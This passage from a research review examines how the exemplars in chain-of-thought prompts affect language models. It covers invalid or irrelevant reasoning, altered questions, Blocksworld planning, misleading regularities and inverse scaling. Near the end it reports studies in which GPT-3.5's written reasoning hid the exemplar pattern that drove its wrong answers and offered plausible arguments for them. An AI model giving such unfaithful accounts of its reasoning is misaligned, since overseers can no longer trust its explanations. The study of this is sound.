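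The words in the exemplars mattered more than the equations. PaLM 62B did no better with equation-only exemplars than with exemplars that had no reasoning. In one example, the model had to find how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. With complete exemplars, it wrote that dogs and cats have 4 legs and birds have 2, and reached 48. With equation-only exemplars, it copied that form, which left no place to mention legs, and wrote 5 + 2 + 10 = 17. Removing only the final equations from the worked exemplars preserved about two-thirds of their gain.

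When the exemplars paired questions about Shawn's toys with solutions about Teddy's cookies, the model often produced the same kind of mismatch. For instance, it answered a question about apples by writing about sweaters. This copying is visible in the trace, though the model copied a flaw in the exemplars rather than a strategy.

Results on other tasks were less uniform. In a task that involved sorting a list of numbers, accuracy was 60.6% with the usual single-digit exemplars and 80.0% with exemplars that used larger integers. A likely reason is that the digits 1 to 9 in order also look like counting, while 11, 23, 34, 48 can only be a sorted list. Wording could matter even more, as GPT-3's sorting accuracy rose from 26.8% to 99.8% when the exemplars kept the same lists but gave the reasoning more briefly.

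Another task asked whether a sentence about sport was plausible, such as one saying that the basketball player Jamal Murray was perfect from the line. PaLM 62B scored 71.1% with exemplars that gave no reasoning and 93.7% with exemplars that did. Its score with reasoning fell to 79.7% when the exemplars used invented names and activities, such as a basketball player juggling paper cups. When the solutions named the wrong sport, it fell to 46.0%, far below the score without reasoning. In a task about dates, however, errors in the exemplars hardly affected accuracy. The model scored 45.2% with ordinary dates and 44.5% with dates after the year 3000, although one of the exemplars with later dates gave April 31 as the day after April 30.

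In the published version of their study, *What Makes Chain-of-Thought Prompting Effective?* (2023), Madaan, Hermann and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that exemplars need to be accurate only as far as accuracy helps convey the task. An exemplar with a wrong sum still shows that the task is arithmetic. But in the sports task, the answer depends on whether the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport, and exemplars with the wrong sports obscure that rule.

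### Replacing the reasoning with nonsense

Wang and colleagues made more drastic changes. They rewrote all eight solutions by hand so that the steps no longer led logically to the answer, but kept the opening facts and the correct final answer. They tried six other changes to valid solutions, either putting the parts in the wrong order or making them irrelevant to the question.

In the exemplar below, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The scores are percentages on 800 GSM8K questions. The first two models are OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, both from 2022. The third is Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on tasks including worked arithmetic.

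| Change | Solution in the exemplar | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 + 42 = 74 in total. 74 − 35 = 39 left | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | The sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more. 10 + 35 = 45. 45 − 6 = 39 left | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah had 32 + 42 = 74 and her sister 32. In total, 74 − 35 = 39 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 65.8 |
| Words out of order | After eating 32, they had 42 left. Leah originally had 32 + 42 = 74 | 25.8 | 41.9 | 63.9 |
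| Both out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah originally had 74 − 35 = 39 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
| Irrelevant words | Patricia's hair must be 32 + 42 = 74 inches long. It needs 74 − 35 = 39 more | 32.8 | 51.8 | 64.9 |
| Irrelevant numbers | Leah had 19 and her sister 31. 19 + 31 = 50. 50 − 29 = 21 left | 27.5 | 47.2 | 64.6 |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia's hair must be 19 + 31 = 50 inches long. It needs 50 − 29 = 21 more | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |
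| No reasoning | 39 | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |

When its exemplars contained invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002 kept 81% of the accuracy it had with valid reasoning. Wang and colleagues also measured how many of the correct intermediate numbers appeared in the model's reasoning, and by that measure it kept about 90%. The often-repeated claim that invalid exemplars retain 80 to 90% of the performance comes from these figures. But the model already scored 15.4% with exemplars that contained no reasoning. Valid reasoning added 33 percentage points to that score, and invalid reasoning added 24, or 73% as much.

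The prompts with valid and invalid exemplars gave different outcomes on 196 of the 800 questions. The model answered 134 of these correctly only with the valid exemplars and 62 only with the invalid ones. Wang and colleagues took the 62 as a sign that valid exemplars are not strongly connected to good answers. The split is much too uneven to be chance, though, so the model did benefit somewhat from valid reasoning.

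The reasoning traces were more surprising than the scores. When text-davinci-002 answered correctly after invalid exemplars, its reasoning was nearly always valid. Its steps were on topic and sensible, and it made the same types of mistakes as it did after valid exemplars.

These solutions don't tell us much about whether a model will copy a bad strategy, because they hardly contained one. Wang and colleagues had to make each solution reach an answer they already knew. In the chocolate solution, the 6 in 45 − 6 = 39 appears nowhere in the problem and is there only to produce 39. A model facing a new question has no known answer to work toward. The exemplars also shared no single wrong method that the model could have carried over to the next question. One, about 3 parked cars and 2 arrivals, multiplied to get 6 and then subtracted 1. Another, about lollipops, added 20 and 12 and divided by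 4.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, tested whether the result held on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 harder tasks on which earlier models had done worse than people. They could test only one model, Codex, with three exemplars per task. Averaged over the tasks, invalid exemplars worked almost as well as valid ones and better than exemplars without reasoning, although the ranking varied from task to task.

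One of their exemplars evaluates the logical expression "not ((not not True))". A valid solution reduces "not not True" to "True", which makes the whole expression false. In the invalid solution, "not not True" becomes "not True" on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives. After another such step, the solution still reaches the correct answer, "False". However, the exemplar opens with the correct rules for brackets and the order of operations, so only part of its reasoning is invalid.

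Schaeffer and colleagues also found mistakes in the published exemplars for three tasks. In one, −41 × −3 became −61 × −3, but the solution still gave the product as 123. Other researchers had assumed these partly invalid exemplars were valid and had reported gains from using them.

### Relevance and order

Wang and colleagues found that text-davinci-002 depended far more on two other properties of the exemplars, relevance and coherence. A solution is relevant if it uses the people, objects and numbers in its question, and coherent if no step depends on a later one. When neither the words nor the numbers were relevant, the model scored 11.0%, below its score with bare exemplars. When the words and numbers were both out of order, it scored 23.1%.

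The model copied the defects of irrelevant or disordered exemplars. Wang and colleagues read 20 traces that followed irrelevant exemplars. Fifteen were irrelevant to the question, and many drifted to stock topics such as cats and dogs or passengers on buses. When the exemplars had their words out of order, 14 of 20 traces were out of order too. The same model did not copy invalid reasoning. One explanation is that a model can change the subject or shuffle its sentences on any question, but the invalid solutions contained nothing it could repeat on a new one.

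Irrelevant numbers may lower accuracy partly because they make the exemplars' answers wrong. With those numbers, the exemplar about Leah ends in 21, although the correct answer to its question is 39. Irrelevant words did not change the answers and lowered accuracy less, to 32.8%.

The pattern was less clear for questions that require two facts in succession, such as finding someone's grandchild by first finding their child. On 125 such questions, text-davinci-002 scored 45.2 out of 100 with valid exemplars, 39.4 with invalid reasoning and 20.6 with bare exemplars, with partial credit for overlapping words. Irrelevant names hurt it slightly more than names in the wrong order, but PaLM did much worse with the wrong order (25.7) than with irrelevant names (47.7). Whether relevance or order matters more therefore depends on the model and the task.

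### Changing the exemplars' questions

In other studies, only the exemplars' questions change, and their answers remain correct. Zheng and Saparov (2023), in *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust*, added typos, replaced words with synonyms, repeated a sentence, or inserted the first step of the solution into the question. They made the same kind of change to the test questions. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and two sizes of Llama 2, all of which are now old.

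Replacing words in the test questions with synonyms lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K by 10 to 12 points when the prompt had one unaltered exemplar or none. Zheng and Saparov also gave the model eight exemplars and varied how many had altered questions. Altering all eight questions instead of none raised accuracy by 3.5 points on average, and by 1.1 to 11.4 points in individual comparisons. Typos were an exception, perhaps because the training data already contained many of them.

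Zheng and Saparov found that the altered exemplars helped with test questions that had the same defects. They did not report whether these exemplars helped or harmed performance on clean questions. The experiment therefore supports a more limited claim than the paper's title, which suggests that noise in exemplars is good for a model.

*When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, from May 2026, fills that gap with newer models. It separates the correctness of an exemplar from its usefulness. An exemplar with question x and answer y is correct if y is the answer that the task assigns to x. Whether it is useful depends on the rest of the prompt and on the questions to come. If R(D) is the model's error rate on those questions with the exemplar set D, the usefulness of exemplar i is

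R(D without i) − R(D)

An exemplar's value is positive if it reduces the model's errors and negative if the model would do better without it, so a correct exemplar can still be harmful. The experiments measured this value for whole sets of exemplars by altering 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the exemplars in a set and testing the model on ordinary questions.

The experiments altered exemplars for three tasks. The first was labeling sentences as positive or negative, with 32 exemplars without reasoning. The changes reversed the meaning of the sentences, for instance from "I can say" to "I can't say" that a film is wonderful, and the labels changed to match. The second task was logical deduction, with 8 worked exemplars. Distracting facts were added to their questions, and the premises were shuffled. The third was arithmetic word problems, with 16 worked exemplars. Irrelevant numbers were added to their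 questions, such as the weight of some marbles in a problem that only required counting them. In the last two tasks, the exemplars' reasoning and answers stayed the same.

| Task and model | No exemplars | Ordinary exemplars | All exemplars altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Llama 2 7B | 96.4 | 100.0 | 56.9 |
| Sentiment, Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 | 98.9 | 66.0 |
| Sentiment, Gemma 4 2B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 83.2 |
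| Sentiment, Qwen3.5 27B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Hard deduction, Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0 | 57.8 | 51.9 |
| Hard deduction, Qwen2.5 14B | 56.5 | 74.5 | 67.6 |
| Hard deduction, Gemma 4 31B | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Hard deduction, Qwen3.5 27B | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| Complex arithmetic, Llama 2 7B | – | 50.5 | 28.2 |
| Complex arithmetic, Llama 2 70B | – | 53.4 | 55.9 |

The largest losses were in sentiment, where the exemplars contained no reasoning. Llama 2 7B still scored 95.0% with half its exemplars altered and 80.3% with three-quarters altered, so a minority of unaltered exemplars was enough to prevent most of the loss.

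Most models did only slightly worse when their worked exemplars were altered. On the hard deduction problems, Qwen2.5 14B did worse with altered exemplars than with ordinary ones, but still much better than with no exemplars. On complex arithmetic, only the smallest of the three Llama 2 models did worse. Qwen3.5 ran with its long reasoning switched off, so the results don't show how a reasoning model would respond.

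A control for the sentiment experiment replaced the exemplars' sentences with neutral statements such as "The sun rises in the east". With all 32 replaced, Llama 2 7B scored 85.6% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 95.1%. Disrupting the prompt therefore explains only part of the loss, and the negated sentences did additional harm.

The other test also altered the questions, and it produced the wide range of scores mentioned in the previous section. Qwen2.5 32B scored 37.3% with ordinary exemplars and 99.2% with altered ones. Altered exemplars that harm a model on ordinary sentences can be very useful on altered sentences, where ordinary exemplars can be harmful.

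A shortcut would explain much of this. In the ordinary exemplars, a word of praise goes with the label "positive", and in the negated ones it goes with "negative". A model that adopts either association will mislabel the other kind of sentence. The study similarly proposes that models start to treat the reversal as part of the task, and it builds a broader theory on that idea. But neither explanation fits the two smallest recent models. On altered questions, altered exemplars lowered accuracy from 46.1% to 28.8% for Gemma 4 2B and from 39.2% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5 2B.

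### Copied form or prior knowledge

Invalid exemplars have two common explanations for why they work. Models may copy the form of a worked solution regardless of its logic, or they may already be able to solve the problems and need only a cue to write out the steps. Wang and colleagues combined the two explanations. In their view, text-davinci-002 had learned to reason in training, and its exemplars mainly specified what the output should look like.

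Flan-PaLM provides the best evidence that models rely on prior knowledge. It had trained on worked arithmetic, and none of the seven changes made any real difference to its GSM8K score. Even with off-topic solutions about Patricia's hair, it scored 64.5%. Exemplars without written steps gave only 21.8%, so the model still needed some sign that it should reason, but almost any steps were enough. Cheng and colleagues' tests with damaged solutions on Qwen2.5 support the same conclusion. The older text-davinci-002, however, went off topic when its exemplars did. It clearly copied their form, but it knew the task less well than Flan-PaLM did.

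If prior knowledge protects a model from bad exemplars, errors should do more damage on unfamiliar tasks. Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, using tasks such as addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. They inserted wrong steps, such as a stray "13 + 8 = 21", into three exemplars but kept all the correct steps and answers. GPT-3.5 scored 46.4% with clean exemplars, and 23.2%, 10.1% and 6.0% with two, four and six wrong steps per exemplar.

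True but irrelevant statements, such as one listing the Earth's five oceans, did less harm. GPT-3.5 scored 26.6% with six of them in each solution. On questions about family relationships, wrong steps lowered its accuracy from 45.7% to 28.3% at worst. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and Zhou and colleagues inserted errors, whereas Wang and colleagues had rewritten whole solutions, so familiarity isn't the only difference between the studies. Still, on base 9 the model didn't use its exemplars only as a cue to reason.

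Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, reported a result that is harder to reconcile with the others. They also used the chocolate problem, keeping its method but falsifying the calculation to read 32 + 42 = 62 and 62 − 35 = 27. With such exemplars, text-davinci-002 fell from 57.5% to 16.5% on GSM8K, below the 26.5% it scored with exemplars that had no reasoning. On the easier task of joining the last letters of two words, putting false letters in the exemplars had practically no effect, and the model still scored 99.5%.

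The contrast between the two tasks suggests that prior knowledge plays a role, since the model was perfect at joining letters with valid exemplars and far from perfect at GSM8K. But the false equations in *Text and Patterns* lowered PaLM 62B's GSM8K score by only 3 points. Ye and colleagues falsified the answers along with the steps, whereas the invalid solutions of Wang and colleagues ended with the right answer. That may be why a sound method with wrong sums hurt text-davinci-002's performance more than an unsound method with a right answer. This explanation is a guess, because no study here varied the method, the sums and the answer separately on one model.

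The number of exemplars also matters. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested 2024 models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 32B. In one set of GSM8K exemplars, they swapped plus with minus and multiplication with division throughout the solutions but left the answers correct. In another, they left the reasoning unchanged but made the answers wrong. With four or five exemplars, neither change had much effect, in line with the earlier studies. With 40, either change cut accuracy by about half.

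Every exemplar in these sets contained the same error, which is easier for a model to pick up than eight unrelated mistakes. The clearest sign that a model picked up such an error comes from the coin task, where the answer is always yes or no. When all the exemplars reasoned correctly but gave the opposite answer, Yang and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter model begin to reverse its own answers. The model could apply this reversal to any new question, unlike the invented steps in the chocolate problem.

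## Tests on problems the demonstrated method does not fit

The experiments in the previous section changed the exemplars and mostly kept the questions the same. Other researchers kept the exemplars sound and readable but chose questions that the exemplars' strategy does not suit. This is a better test of strategy copying, because copying a sound strategy can now make the model's answers worse. There are three kinds of mismatch, and copying affects the answer differently in each.

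| Mismatch | Example | Result of copying the strategy correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The question is larger than the exemplars | The exemplars stack two or three blocks, and the question asks for twelve | A right answer |
| A simpler strategy exists | The exemplars need three water jars, and the question needs only two | Usually a right answer, reached the long way |
| The exemplars share an accidental regularity | In the exemplars every good bet wins, and in the question a bad bet wins | A wrong answer |

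Copying is harmful, as defined earlier, only if following the exemplars' strategy correctly gives a wrong answer. Accidental regularities in the exemplars reliably meet that condition. A model that fails on larger problems may instead have copied too little of the strategy.

### Larger problems

Blocksworld is a standard test for planning programs. A hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks, and can pick up only a block with nothing on top of it. The task is to list moves that turn the starting arrangement into the goal. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, chose Blocksworld because they could generate problems of any size and check every plan with a program. They tested three older models, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, with chain-of-thought prompts at five levels of generality.

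| Prompt | What it contains | Problems it should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | "Let's think step by step" | Any |
| Progression proof | Exemplars that explain why each move is legal and what it changes | Any planning problem in the same formal language |
| Universal algorithm | Exemplars that put every block on the table, then build the goal from the bottom up | Any Blocksworld problem |
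| Stacking | Exemplars that start with every block on the table and build one stack | Problems of that kind |
| Alphabetical stacking | The same, but the letters in the goal always run in alphabetical order | Only those goals |

The main comparison used 261 problems in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single stack. These problems take very little reasoning. For example, if the goal is C on A and A on B, B must be the base, so the hand picks up A and puts it on B, then picks up C and puts it on A. The table shows the percentage of correct plans.

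| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | 3.8 | 19.1 | 10.0 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 5.0 | 21.0 | 10.3 |
| Bare exemplars, general problems | 6.1 | 13.7 | 16.4 |
| Bare exemplars, stacking problems | 8.8 | 18.0 | 15.7 |
| Worked exemplars, progression proof | 6.9 | 15.3 | 4.6 |
| Worked exemplars, universal algorithm | 51.3 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| Worked exemplars, stacking | 59.3 | 40.6 | 24.5 |

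The universal algorithm prompt raised GPT-4 from 3.8% to 51.3%, about 47 of the 55 points gained with the stacking prompt, which reached 59.3%. The universal algorithm also came within 4 points of the stacking prompt on GPT-4-Turbo and beat it by 13 points on Claude 3 Opus. These figures don't support Stechly and colleagues' claim that only the most specific prompt comes anywhere near the rise to 59.3% on GPT-4, which they emphasise.

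The universal algorithm was also the harder prompt to apply. Its exemplars begin with towers that the hand must take apart, but the test problems had no towers. The models had to recognise that the first half of the method was unnecessary and carry out only the second half. They often did, so they could use a strategy on problems that looked different from the exemplars.

The progression proof barely helped GPT-4, although its exemplars contained correct reasoning about every move in the right format. That reasoning only established that each move was legal. The universal algorithm's exemplars also explained how to choose the next move, and they helped a great deal. This suggests that GPT-4 took a strategy from its exemplars as well as a style.

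A weaker version of the summary holds. The two most general prompts hardly helped, so the exemplars had to contain a method specific to Blocksworld. The exemplars showed how to build stacks of two and three blocks, while the problems required stacks of 3 to 20, and an ordinary planning program solved all of them. The models' accuracy fell steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew, and the worked exemplars stopped helping after a handful of blocks.

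The models did copy wording. One exemplar's solution includes the remarks that the goal mentions only blocks A, B and C and that all other blocks can be ignored. GPT-4 repeated both remarks on a question that had no other blocks. It also reused the exemplar's sentences about double-checking the goal, changing the letters to fit the new problem. Its plan was correct.

### Letters, coins and arithmetic

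Stechly and colleagues then tested GPT-4-Turbo on simpler tasks that they could also make longer. Two of these, the coin puzzle and joining the last letters of words, came from the original chain-of-thought study. In one variant of the letter task, the model had to join the last vowels, and in the other it had to join letter 1 of word 1, letter 2 of word 2, and so on. The arithmetic task was to simplify expressions such as 3/(9 − (5 + 1)), in which every step gives a whole number from 1 to 9. The results are percentages over all lengths.

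| Task | No exemplars, direct answer | Zero-shot chain of thought | Worked exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips, 1 to 28 people | 56.4 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| Last letters, 1 to 20 words | 10.0 | 52.5 | 51.1 |
| Last vowels | 5.8 | – | 27.0 |
| First letter, second letter, and so on | 1.8 | – | 26.0 |
| Arithmetic, 1 to 29 operations | 24.1 | 56.1 | 50.4 |
| Arithmetic, with a note that each step gives one digit | 45.6 | 42.8 | 69.3 |

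The coin puzzle is an exception to the general failure on longer problems. The printed exemplars involve at most three people, but in a longer version of the test, accuracy first dropped below 90% at 31 people. Stechly and colleagues point out that the puzzle takes little more than counting, though the model still extended the method to problems about ten times as long as those in the exemplars.

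The exemplars had no consistent harmful effect. On the last-letter task, accuracy fell as the lists grew, until it was no better than with direct answers. The short exemplars do not seem to have caused this by leading the model to use a method suited only to short lists. If they had, the model should have done better without them, but its average was almost the same either way (52.5% and 51.1%). In arithmetic, worked exemplars did 6 points worse than a simple request to reason, but with the note about single digits, they did 27 points better.

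### Copying or errors in execution

On long lists, GPT-4-Turbo's final string tended to contain the right letters in the wrong order or number. Stechly and colleagues took this as a sign that the exemplars had changed the style of the output without teaching a procedure. However, a model that used the right procedure but skipped or repeated items in the list would make the same mistakes.

One printed response on the variant with first and second letters contains both kinds of error. The words were "Analy Daniel", so the answer is "aa", the first letter of "Analy" and the second of "Daniel". The model found both letters, but then went back to "Analy" for a third letter and continued through a sixth, ending with "aaaiye". This procedure was wrong. Both exemplars stopped when the words ran out, and copying them more closely would have given the right answer. The model also got a letter wrong,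 since the sixth letter of "Daniel" is l, not e.

Stechly and colleagues considered whether small errors might simply accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all n steps right with probability

pⁿ

A model that is right 98% of the time on each step would solve 56% of problems with 29 steps, and one that is right 95% of the time would solve 23%. To test whether errors on single steps explained the failures, Stechly and colleagues listed all 118 calculations with one-digit numbers that have a one-digit result. GPT-4-Turbo and four other models got every one right. Stechly and colleagues concluded that the models could carry out the algorithm's steps but had not learned the algorithm.

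That conclusion is too strong, because calculating is only part of each step. The model must also find the innermost bracket, replace it with the result, and copy the rest of the expression. A model that always adds 5 + 1 correctly may still drop a bracket. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these skills more clearly. One of its tasks is a puzzle with two water jugs, in which each move is simple but the solver must keep track of both water levels. It too found errors in tracking the water levels and following the rules for valid moves.

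Two further results suggest that execution errors play a part. Stechly and colleagues tried self-consistency with five traces per Blocksworld problem. For most problems, the five plans were all different, so there was usually no majority. A model that rigidly followed one unsuitable strategy would be more likely to repeat itself. *Bridging the Reasoning Gap* (2025) found that retrying failed Blocksworld problems was effective, even when the models were given no information about their errors. Retrying would help less if the models had no workable method.

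A failure to extend a method is therefore weak evidence of strategy copying. If the exemplars' length caused the failure, we would expect errors such as plans that stop after two or three blocks. Researchers could compare how often such plans occur with short and long exemplars, but they could not identify them from accuracy alone.

### A simpler method

The classic tests of this mismatch are Luchins's water-jar experiments. *Overcoming the Mental Set Effect in Programming Problem Solving* (2023) describes a series of 11 problems in two sets and notes that later studies replicated the mental set effect. In one practice problem, jars A, B and C have capacities of 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure 100. Filling A from a full B leaves 106 units in B, and filling C twice from B then leaves 100, so the method is B − A − 2C.

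In the later problem with a goal of 18, described in the first section, the practised method is longer than necessary but still gives the right answer. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a goal of 25, the practised method gives 42, while A − C gives 25. Only the second problem can therefore show whether copying the method leads people to a wrong answer.

Haq and colleagues compared their shortcut problems for language models, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, with problems such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 3 + ?, where nothing cancels. The number of steps in the models' solutions didn't change. The models may have been stuck on the long method, but a model that always adds up the left side would behave the same without any practice. The test was also too small to settle the question.

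*SenseMath* (2026) tests arithmetic shortcuts more broadly, in five models including Qwen3-30B and GPT-4.1-mini. It tests whether the models use shortcuts unprompted, whether they can do so when told to, and whether they misuse shortcuts where they don't apply. When the models reasoned step by step, they used shortcuts more often as the numbers got longer, so they were not fixed on one method, at least without practice problems to influence them. GPT-4.1-mini got nearly all the four-digit problems right with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so its accuracy on them would hardly reveal a change of method.

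Psychologists also call mental set the Einstellung effect, and some researchers use that name for habits that models acquire in training. *MedEinst* (2026) tests whether models keep to a typical diagnosis when a case contains subtle evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a "bias trap rate" of 60.9%, significantly higher than that of less capable models, and size had no meaningful relationship to robustness across the models tested. This is good evidence that capable models can stick to a familiar answer, but we can learn little from it about exemplars because the habit did not come from solved problems in the prompt.

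An experiment closer to Luchins's would prompt a model with exemplars that all use B − A − 2C in one group of runs and with no exemplars in another, then compare how often the model uses the short method in each group. The experimenter would have to sort the traces by strategy, as Jang and colleagues did with scientific problems.

### Accidental regularities

A few exemplars are usually consistent with more than one rule. If all the exemplars that call for "yes" also share another feature, a model may rely on that feature instead. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) reported two tests of this kind in *Inverse Scaling*. They had run a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, a pattern known as inverse scaling, and awarded prizes to 11 of 99 submissions.

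One winning task, hindsight neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In one of its questions, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and wins $5. The correct way to judge the bet is by its expected value, the average result weighted by probability:

0.94 × (−50) + 0.06 × 5 = −46.70

The correct answer to the question about David is no, because he made a bad decision and got lucky. The question follows ten bare exemplars in which every good bet wins and every bad one loses. Their answers are all correct, but they fit the rules "say yes if the expected value is positive" and "say yes if the player won" equally well.

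The smallest models guessed at random. As models grew, many fell below chance, which means they had picked up the wrong rule and applied it fairly consistently. This is more informative than a simple fall in accuracy because the errors all match what the accidental rule predicts.

The other task, repetitive algebra, uses simple equations such as 73 = a + 34. The first nine exemplars all have the answer 39, and the tenth has the answer 35. The test question has the answer 39 again, and in the example that McKenzie and colleagues print, it repeats the ninth exemplar's equation with a different letter. The scoring program compares the probabilities that the model gives to 39 and 35. A model that copies the latest answer gets the question wrong, so a low score is evidence of copying. A high score doesn't rule out copying, because a model can get the question right without doing any algebra if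 it copies the most common answer.

On repetitive algebra, larger models did worse in some families, including GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, and better in others. GPT-4 did well on both tasks.

### What happened in larger and newer models

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran both tasks on four sizes of PaLM. They also tried adding a complete solved test before the usual prompt. The solved test contained the exemplars, a question and its correct answer, given either alone or with reasoning. The scores are percentages.

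| Task and prompt | PaLM 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect, original | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| With a solved test, bare answer | 54.0 | 14.0 | 61.3 | 86.7 |
| With a solved test, reasoning added | 54.9 | 56.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Repetitive algebra, original | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 |
| With a solved test, bare answer | 7.4 | 16.9 | 36.8 | 79.3 |
| With a solved test, reasoning added | 1.8 | 46.0 | 51.2 | 64.5 |

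On the hindsight neglect task, PaLM 8B did much worse than chance, but PaLM 540B mostly used the right rule. Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that small models can follow neither the easy rule nor the right one, medium-sized models can follow the easy one, and large models can ignore it and follow the right one. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

Adding reasoning to the solved test made a large difference to the medium-sized models, raising PaLM 62B from 61.3% to 90.8%. This is probably because written reasoning shows which rule produced the answer. An exemplar that calculates the expected value before answering is harder to mistake for an instruction to look at who won than one that gives only the answer. However, the model also wrote its own reasoning when the exemplar included it, which may account for part of the gain.

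PaLM 540B scored 79.3% on repetitive algebra without reasoning and 64.5% with it, but the two scores were measured differently. Without reasoning, the scoring program took the more probable of two given answers, whereas with reasoning the model had to write the correct answer itself. The drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model copied more.

Newer models have largely solved both tasks. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning models Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini with different amounts of reasoning. Most had near-perfect accuracy on both tasks, and the amount of reasoning made little difference. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents hindsight neglect as an example of inverse scaling, which holds for many models in the contest but is out of date for recent ones. The test questions have been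 public for years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

Gema and colleagues also built a test in which models predicted students' grades from details such as hours of study. The exemplars contained only student records with the grade filled in. Students who studied more had higher grades overall, but lower grades within each group. The typical error on a ten-point scale was 0.2 to 0.25 when the exemplars and the question came from the same group, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from different groups. Increasing the reasoning from about 100 to 20,000 tokens didn't help.

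These reasoning models clearly relied on their exemplars. It is less clear that they had enough information to avoid the error, because records from one group don't show the usual grades in another. A careful person with the same records might make the same error. Hindsight neglect questions, by contrast, contain all the information needed to answer them correctly.

Exemplars can also share a pattern in the position of the correct answer. Infants who have repeatedly found a toy under box A often keep searching there after watching someone hide it under box B. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han et al., 2024) imitated this with bare multiple-choice exemplars whose correct answer was always A, followed by a question with a different correct answer. More exemplars led to more errors, as we would expect if the exemplars caused them. Larger models and models with better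 training data resisted the pattern more.

### Misleading exemplars when the model reasons

In most of these tests, the model answered directly. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo write out its reasoning before it answered. They tested three kinds of misleading exemplar:

- In the wrong-label test, the prompt included the test question itself as an exemplar with a wrong answer, along with an instruction to ignore any wrong labels.
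- In the squares test, a black square stood next to the correct option in every exemplar, but next to a wrong option in the question.
- The third test was hindsight neglect.

All three used exemplars that contained no reasoning. The model reasoned without an example to copy, so none of them is strictly a test of few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

Chua and colleagues measured how often the model gave the wrong answer that the exemplars favoured, and subtracted how often it gave that answer without the misleading pattern. For hindsight neglect, the comparison prompt also contained exemplars, but the outcome matched the expected value in only half of them. This is the kind of mixed set recommended in the first section. The difference was 34 percentage points for hindsight neglect, 52 for the squares and 36 for the wrong label.

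Asking a model to reason doesn't reliably protect it from misleading patterns, though it may help with some. Chua and colleagues found that repetitive algebra didn't affect GPT-3.5 when it reasoned step by step. A pattern in which the answer was always A had too weak an effect to be useful in their study.

Chua and colleagues also read 116 traces from these three tests in which the pattern in the exemplars had misled GPT-3.5, and found no mention of it. Some traces instead contained plausible arguments for the wrong answer. For example, the correct answer to a question about what would most likely produce stronger economic growth was investment tax credits. After an exemplar with a wrong label, GPT-3.5 chose a falling stock of capital goods, with the explanation that this can be a sign of businesses investing in newer and more efficient technology. Someone who read only that trace would see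 a poor argument about economics and have no reason to suspect the exemplar.

Chua and colleagues then tried to make the model less susceptible. They first collected its reasoning on ordinary questions. Next, they added to each question a user's suggestion of a randomly chosen answer, and fine-tuned the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They call this bias-augmented consistency training. It doesn't require correct answers, because the aim is only to make the model reason the same way with and without the suggestion. They also trained a control model further on its own answers to unaltered questions.

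The training contained no misleading exemplars, so any improvement on them had to carry over from training on the user's suggestions. The table gives the effect of each pattern in percentage points.

| Misleading pattern | Before training | Control training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black squares | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Hindsight neglect | 34 | 33 | 25 |

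The effect of the squares fell by 31 points, but the control training also produced 18 points of that drop. Consistency training therefore accounted for a drop of about 13 points for the squares, 18 for the wrong label and 8 for hindsight neglect. The wrong label is the most similar to what the model trained on, because both suggest a particular answer. In hindsight neglect, the exemplars suggest a wrong rule, and most of that effect remained.

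A model that learned to ignore its exemplars would also lose their benefits. Chua and colleagues tested for this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where ordinary exemplars helped GPT-3.5. With exemplars, accuracy after consistency training was 71%, the same as the control model's and 3 points lower than before any training. Accuracy fell more, from 52.4% to 45.0%, on tasks that required the model to repeat a user's mistakes exactly.

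## Examples that displace a formula the model knows

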